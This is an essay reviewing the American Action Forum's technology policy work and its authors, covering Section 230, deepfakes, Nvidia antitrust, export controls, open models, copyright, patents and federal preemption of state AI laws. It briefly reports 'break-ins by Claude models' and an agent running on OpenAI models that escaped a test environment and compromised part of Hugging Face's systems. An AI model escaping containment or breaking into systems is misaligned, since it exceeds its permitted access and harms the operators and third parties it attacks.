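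Less than two months later, a federal appeals court used that reasoning against TikTok. A ten-year-old girl had died after attempting the "blackout challenge," in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her family said TikTok's algorithm had recommended videos of it to her. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendations are its own speech, and that Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. It therefore allowed the lawsuit to continue, without deciding whether TikTok was liable. The Second Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook's recommendations in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), and the Supreme Court had avoided the question in 2023.

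The Third Circuit's reasoning has a gap. A newspaper's choice of which letters to print is its own expression, but it is also what a publisher does, and Section 230 bars treating platforms as publishers of their users' posts. The best argument for the ruling is that TikTok's system, not a user, selected a choking video to show this particular child, and the family objected to that selection as well as to the video.

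In *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, Huddleston argues that the ruling creates a new moderator's dilemma, in which a platform can either restrict what it recommends or carry on and accept the lawsuits. She expects many platforms to be cautious, for example by not recommending religious posts that might look extremist or exercise posts that someone might blame for an eating disorder. She adds that algorithms carry out or assist with more than 90 percent of content moderation, and that human moderators are slower and can be traumatized by what they see.

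This goes further than *Anderson* does. The court considered recommendations that the user hadn't asked for, and it distinguished them from search results. Section 230's second protection still covers deleting spam or violent videos, whether a person or a program does it, so much of the work counted in her 90 percent figure is probably protected. She is more persuasive about ranking, because a review site that pushes suspicious reviews to the bottom is also recommending the ones at the top.

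Huddleston thinks that most of these lawsuits would fail anyway, because the First Amendment makes it very hard to hold someone liable for speech that allegedly inspired a harmful act. She gives the example of courts dismissing claims that an Ozzy Osbourne song caused a teenager's suicide. Her objection to *Anderson* is therefore largely that platforms would have to pay to defend lawsuits they would eventually win.

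That cost may now rise on the West Coast. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Cope explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that a company can no longer appeal immediately if a judge refuses to dismiss a case under Section 230. Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that quick dismissal was the whole point of the law. Judges can still dismiss weak cases at the start, so the extra cost will fall on companies whose first request for dismissal fails. If Huddleston is right, some small sites should start to close or drop features.

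Her expectation that plaintiffs will lose is also less certain now. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta has asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out a verdict that held it and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta says she was addicted to other people's content, which Section 230 covers, rather than to the platforms themselves.

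### The case for making platforms liable

Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College, made the opposing case to a House subcommittee in April 2024. She argued that a law written for the early internet now protects companies that make money by holding people's attention. Their algorithms, she said, spread whatever holds attention best, including harmful material, and the companies have little reason to change them because they aren't liable for the damage. She wanted Congress to repeal the law's immunity.

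Huddleston doesn't answer Stanger directly in her article, but she would probably reply that repeal would bring back the original dilemma, that platforms would remove a lot of lawful speech, and that the largest companies would cope best. This is a serious objection to repeal, but it doesn't refute Stanger's point about incentives, because Section 230 could both help startups and make Meta careless.

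Other critics, such as Citron and Franks (2020) in *The Internet as a Speech Machine and Other Myths Confounding Section 230*, favor a narrower change that would keep the immunity for platforms that take reasonable steps against seriously harmful illegal uses. But a court needs evidence to decide what was reasonable, so even a careful company might have to pay for discovery. Congress could reduce that problem by applying the rule only to very large companies, as Hawley's bill did. That would answer most of Huddleston's argument about competition, but not her worry that the biggest platforms would remove too much.

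### AI that writes

Huddleston leaves a full discussion of generative AI for another time, but she expects *Anderson* to hurt it. She describes a chatbot's answer as "a form of recommendation" based on large amounts of information, so she thinks chatbots are unlikely to get protection if recommendations lose it.

*Anderson* clearly matters for AI that ranks posts, but it is a weak comparison for AI that writes. A recommendation directs people to something another person made, while a chatbot can produce a false statement that appears in none of its sources. Section 230 doesn't protect anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Chatbots could therefore fall outside the law's protection even if the Third Circuit was wrong about TikTok.

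In July 2026, Glyn Moody reported in Techdirt on a German case in which Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. A Munich court found that the summaries made connections that were not in any of the linked pages, and it treated the summaries as Google's own content. Section 230 doesn't apply in Germany, but American courts will also have to decide who created such text. They may be more lenient when an AI system mostly quotes its sources, since one appeals court has already held that Section 230 covers the short extracts in Google's search results.

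Huddleston writes that Cox and Wyden "have not clearly stated" whether their law, Section 230, covers AI-generated content. Inserra reports that both have said it does not, and the interview Huddleston cites has a headline to the same effect. Inserra expects many judges to agree with them and suggests that AI may need its own liability law. A separate law seems more realistic than relying on Section 230.

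### After AAF

Before joining AAF, Huddleston was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. After AAF, she was policy counsel at NetChoice and then moved to the Cato Institute, where she is now a senior fellow. She also teaches at George Mason's law school. The author note in her *Anderson* article lists only her Cato and law school positions. Readers would have benefited from knowing that she had worked for the plaintiff in the *NetChoice* cases, although she held much the same views at AAF.

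Her Cato biography now lists AI first among her topics. She generally opposes restrictions on AI development. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, Huddleston (2026) writes that there are "better solutions" to people's concerns than shutting down innovation. This is a reasonable objection to a complete halt, but some of the solutions are still unreliable, as the break-ins by Claude models show.

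In *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (November 2026), she defends open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, run and modify. She argues that policies preventing competitive open-source models from developing in the United States would damage the country's AI industry. As with Section 230, she is concerned about rules that reduce competition. However, unlike a harmful post, which a website can delete, a dangerous model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, so the case for testing a model before release is stronger than the case for checking posts before they appear.

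## Jeffrey Westling, his analysts and Nick Krosse: from deepfakes to federal AI law

Analysts did much of the writing on AI that AAF published under Jeffrey Westling. AAF lists Westling's research fields as telecommunications, online content and antitrust. Its *Angela Luna* page lists the policy analyst's field as AI, including copyright, the workforce, openness, privacy and transparency. Luna wrote *COPIED Act of 2024*, *The DOJ and Nvidia*, *AI Export Controls*, *AI Policy in Transition* and *Is AI an Inventor Under Patent Law?*, according to AAF's press releases. Another analyst, Joshua Levine, wrote comments with Danny Doherty in February 2024 on federal guidelines for developing and evaluating AI, according to AAF's *Joshua Levine* page. AAF published two more insights, on export controls and open models, in 2026, when Westling had probably left.

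### Westling on deepfakes

Westling's own work on AI was mostly about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made video or audio of people saying or doing things they never did. Before joining AAF, Westling was a legal fellow in the office of Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, and worked at the R Street Institute. R Street's list of Westling's research is mostly about broadband and spectrum. It includes a short paper on deepfakes but nothing on regulating AI as a whole.

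In a longer 2019 paper, *Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?*, Westling argued that society would probably adapt to deepfakes, as it had adapted to doctored photographs. People learn that a medium can mislead them, so they give more weight to where an image came from and less to how real it looks.

That is plausible for a fake video of a president, which thousands of people will check within hours. It is less reassuring about a fake phone call from a relative who needs money, because the scam only has to work for a few minutes. A sexual deepfake can also humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. If people come to distrust video in general, politicians can more easily dismiss genuine recordings.

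### The compendium and the bill tracker

The American Action Forum's *Compendium of AAF Insights on Artificial Intelligence* groups the team's work under global competitiveness, legislation, intellectual property, market competition and children's online safety. It generally argues that the United States "can't win this race by playing defense alone" and also needs research, skilled workers and data. This is close to Rinehart's 2019 agenda, but competition from China is now a much bigger part of the argument.

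The team also kept American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker*, which sorts federal AI bills into five categories, including "Enabling AI Use," "Government Use" and "Mitigating Harms." For each bill, it gives the sponsor, committee, funding and a summary, and explains how agencies would carry out the bill and who would enforce it. The funding column shows that most of the bills would have given agencies new work without appropriating money for it.

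The categories are less reliable. The May 2024 version puts a bill requiring a disclaimer on everything a generative model produces under "Enabling AI Use," but a similar bill requiring watermarks on AI-generated content under "Mitigating Harms." A bill requiring parental consent before children use AI products is also under "Enabling AI Use." Counting the bills in each category would therefore give a misleading picture of whether Congress wanted to promote or restrict AI.

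### From premise to recommendation: the Nvidia insight

In September 2024, Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, in an antitrust investigation. Nvidia said it had not received a subpoena. In the insight *The DOJ and Nvidia*, Luna treats the subpoenas as fact and asks what the department should look for.

Luna puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at between 70 and 95 percent. She explains that a company breaks the law when it uses unfair practices that reduce competition and hurt consumers, not simply by having a large market share or even a monopoly.

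She identifies two ways Nvidia might have done that. One is tying, or forcing customers to buy one product to get another. If Nvidia sold its chips only to customers who also bought its networking equipment, a rival with better equipment would lose sales for reasons unrelated to quality. The other is buying companies to weaken competition. The department was looking at Nvidia's purchase of RunAI, whose software manages AI computing.

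Luna then defends Nvidia, writing that Apple and Amazon also sell integrated products and services, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company prioritized customers who could use its chips immediately, to prevent stockpiling. She argues that the Biden administration tended to target companies for their size, and that doing so to Nvidia could drive AI developers abroad. She says the department "should bring its case" if Nvidia is using monopoly power to tie products together, but concludes that Congress should oversee the antitrust agencies to keep them focused on conduct.

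Luna's account of the law is sound, and her last point is fairer to the government than one might expect from a free-market institute. But she gives no evidence that the department was pursuing Nvidia for its size. By her own account, it was investigating tying and an acquisition, which is the conduct she wants it to investigate. Apple and Amazon are poor examples of harmless integration, since the federal government had sued both for illegal monopolization by the time she wrote. An antitrust case would restrict Nvidia, not its customers, so it is hard to see why developers would leave the country over it.

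Luna also worries that an investigation "without clear evidence of wrongdoing" could disrupt the market, but an investigation is how investigators collect that evidence. She herself notes that a merger is much harder to undo once complete, which is a reason to investigate early.

Politicians disagreed about the inquiry. Senator Elizabeth Warren welcomed it in a letter to the department. President Trump later said he had considered breaking up Nvidia "before I learned the facts of life," according to SiliconANGLE's *In AI Action Plan speech, Trump reveals he considered breaking up Nvidia* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Nvidia Is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* raises the possibility that governments will treat Nvidia leniently because they consider AI geopolitically urgent. Luna's principle that size is no reason to prosecute a company also implies that governments shouldn't spare one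 because of its national importance.

### Export controls

In late 2024, Luna's *AI Export Controls* described two gaps in US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could rent computing power on restricted chips through cloud services, and they could use American AI models. Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military built an intelligence tool on Llama, a model Meta had released publicly.

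Two bills would have closed these gaps. The Remote Access Security Act would have extended export controls to cloud access. The ENFORCE Act would have let the Commerce Department require licenses to export AI systems that could threaten national security, including systems that someone "could foreseeably" modify to become dangerous.

Luna thought this language was too broad. Face recognition helps banks identify customers and helps armies track people, so a bank's software could need a license. Companies might have to wait for several agencies to approve models that were still in development. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign student counts as an export, even inside the United States. American computer science departments have many such students, so the paperwork could push research out of universities and into companies.

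She proposes instead to control the underlying models, and perhaps specific uses such as autonomous weapons, while leaving ordinary commercial applications alone. That is a sensible way to protect the bank, but it doesn't deal with Llama, because the only way to keep an open model from China's military is to stop the developer from releasing it. AAF later argued against such restrictions in its work on open models.

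By 2026 the team had become more accepting of export controls and expected less from them. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that controls can slow China's progress but not stop it. It cites smuggling, weaker rules in allied countries and the Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc, which delayed the spread of technology without preventing it. It also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built very capable models despite the restrictions. But DeepSeek's success doesn't show how much the restrictions held it back, because nobody knows what it would have built with more chips.

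The insight also reports that American firms had 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, made up of Nvidia's 67 percent, Google's 18 percent and Amazon's 11 percent. Nvidia sells most of its chips to other companies, so the figure appears to measure who designed the chips rather than who owns or uses them. It shows that the United States has a lot of influence over supply, but an Nvidia chip smuggled into China would presumably still count toward the American share.

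*Beyond Chips* describes four bills without endorsing any of them. One, the Remote Access Security Act, had already passed the House. The others would require better tracking of chips, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and write limits on the most advanced chips into law. Supporters of strong controls want Congress to go ahead. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, said controls are important to preserving America's technological, economic and military advantages over China. AAF's more cautious conclusion is compatible with that, since a delay of even a year or two could matter a lot if AI keeps improving quickly.

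### Open models

American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, also from 2026, covers fully open-source models and "open-weight" models. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers a model learned in training but usually not the training data or code. Its economic argument is that open models are cheap and give users more control. It cites a study in which proprietary models cost six times as much on average, and an estimate that switching to open models could have saved users $24.8 billion in 2025. AT&T used open models for about a quarter of its AI work and expected that share to reach 80 percent.

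In one example, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with a proprietary model, but the model's safety restrictions blocked the work. It then used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which also let Hugging Face keep sensitive data on its own computers.

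This is good evidence that open models can help defenders. But a model that will analyze an attack for Hugging Face may also help someone plan one. Proprietary developers could solve much of the defenders' problem by giving verified security teams access to less restricted models.

Many of the most popular open models are now Chinese, and the Trump administration was considering whether to restrict American companies' use of them. AAF's insight warns that restrictions would reduce competition and leave American developers with fewer models. It recommends an "evidence-based approach" because evidence of the extra risk from open models "remains limited." It doesn't say what evidence would justify a restriction, and Rinehart's argument for waiting has the same gap.

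More than 20 companies signed a letter, apparently Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), against "premature restrictions." Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since anyone who runs one themselves needs chips.

### Copyright and patents

In July 2024 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the COPIED Act, which would have created standards for labeling the origin of digital content. It would also have prohibited companies from training AI on labeled content without the owner's consent, so artists could have opted out of AI training by labeling their work.

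In American Action Forum's *COPIED Act of 2024* (2024), Luna objects to the bill mostly on the grounds of fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts were already deciding whether fair use covers AI training, and the bill would have settled the question against developers. She adds that its ban on altering labels could apply to parody, and that developers might lose access to data they need. American Action Forum advises Congress to wait for the courts.

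Waiting makes more sense here than in Rinehart's general case against early regulation, because the lawsuits will eventually settle what current law means. But Congress wrote fair use into copyright law and can narrow it, within the limits of the First Amendment, if it thinks artists deserve more protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The COPIED Act's Copyright Poison-Pill* (2024) offers a more practical solution by keeping the work on labeling standards and removing the liability for training.

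Luna was more open to changing patent law. American patents must name a human inventor, and a person who uses AI must make a "significant contribution" to the idea. In *Is AI an Inventor Under Patent Law?* (published in 2025), she worries that companies will invest less in AI-driven research if they can't patent the results. She suggests that Congress or the executive branch might allow patents on inventions with little or no human contribution.

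Luna's main example is DABUS, an AI system that its creator, Stephen Thaler, named as the inventor of a food container and a beacon. She writes that Australia and South Africa accepted DABUS as an inventor. She is wrong about Australia, where an appeals court overturned Thaler's win in 2022.

She also gives a strong argument against her own suggestion. A patent is a 20-year monopoly that rewards inventors for the cost and effort of inventing something. If AI makes invention cheap, the public gets less in return for that monopoly, so prizes or narrower protections might work better. There is also already a strong incentive to invest in AI research, and she has no data on projects that companies abandoned for lack of a patent.

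The Patent Office revised its guidance later in 2025 and now treats AI as a sophisticated laboratory tool. Sterne Kessler, a law firm that handles patents, warns in *AI Is Inventing Molecules* that this could produce patents that are invalid from the day they issue. The firm's lawyers propose letting the owner of an invention apply without naming an inventor. That would remove the legal problem, but it wouldn't resolve Luna's doubt about whether an invention that cost little to develop deserves 20 years of protection.

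### One national standard or fifty

Luna wrote *AI Policy in Transition* between Trump's 2024 election and his inauguration. She explains that supporters of preemption want to spare companies from "juggling 50 different rulebooks," while supporters of state laws think states can tailor rules to their own needs. She doesn't choose between them, but the compendium leans toward a national approach, describing state rules as a source of "confusion and fragmentation."

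Congress has struggled to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*. The Center for American Progress, which opposes such bans, cautions that the vote exaggerates the opposition, because the proposal failed partly over how its drafters made it fit budget rules. House Republicans considered attaching a similar ban to the annual defense bill but gave up. In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to draft a national framework, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

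The White House published that framework on March 20, 2026. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens," and covers six other subjects, including children's safety, intellectual property and free speech. Pelican Institute's *A Foundation to Build Upon* notes that states could still enforce general laws protecting children. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supports the plan on economic and geopolitical grounds. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls the four-page document "thin on details," which is fair, since the plan's effect depends almost entirely on which burdens count as undue.

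In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act, which is much more specific. Mollenkamp reports in CQ Roll Call that the 269-page text is mainly about model safety and effects on workers, and that it would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will need support from both parties.

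The effect on existing laws would depend on what counts as AI "development." California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027. Both clearly regulate development. Colorado's AI Act and California's rules on automated decisions deal largely with how businesses use AI, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that broad wording could make both unenforceable.

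The case for state action is that states have passed laws while Congress has not. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that the fear of a patchwork of state laws "bears little resemblance to reality," because those laws increasingly work as national standards. This seems right for the most advanced models. Only a few companies build them, and a company that has written a safety framework for California can reuse most of it in New York. The patchwork is a bigger problem for rules on automated decisions, which affect far more businesses, many of them small.

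The draft Act would therefore preempt state laws in the area where they conflict least. There are still good reasons for federal rules on advanced models. A federal agency can use classified intelligence about cyberattacks, for instance, and it is odd for California's legislature to set policy for the whole country. These reasons support a strong federal law, but they don't justify preempting state laws first.

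Americans for Prosperity (2026) organized a coalition letter supporting temporary preemption, to give Congress time to write a national framework while existing laws continue to apply. But companies freed from state rules might have little reason to help Congress finish. Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus that avoids this problem: "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework." The draft Act meets that condition in form, since it combines preemption with federal rules.

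### Later careers and the new director

Westling is now a senior scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics, where Rinehart once directed operations. He works mainly on broadband and spectrum. In comments to the federal government, the International Center for Law & Economics (2025) warned that fragmented rules among federal agencies as well as states could weaken the American AI industry.

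Levine is director of Technology and Statecraft at the Foundation for American Innovation, according to George Mason University's *Joshua Levine* page. The foundation is friendlier to export controls than Luna was in 2024. Its *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* urges Congress to include tighter controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in the annual defense bill. Juan Londoño, who contributed to Williams, Savickas and colleagues' *Comments of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance* on the White House's AI plans, also appears to have been an AAF technology analyst before Luna.

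Nick Krosse, the director in 2026, has a master's degree in economics and studied television regulation and net neutrality as a fellow at the Mercatus Center. He was then a research analyst at the Charles Koch Institute. Just before joining AAF, he managed grants on digital speech at Stand Together Trust, part of the philanthropic network that Charles Koch founded. AAF has apparently published no AI article under his name, although he was probably already director when *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* came out.
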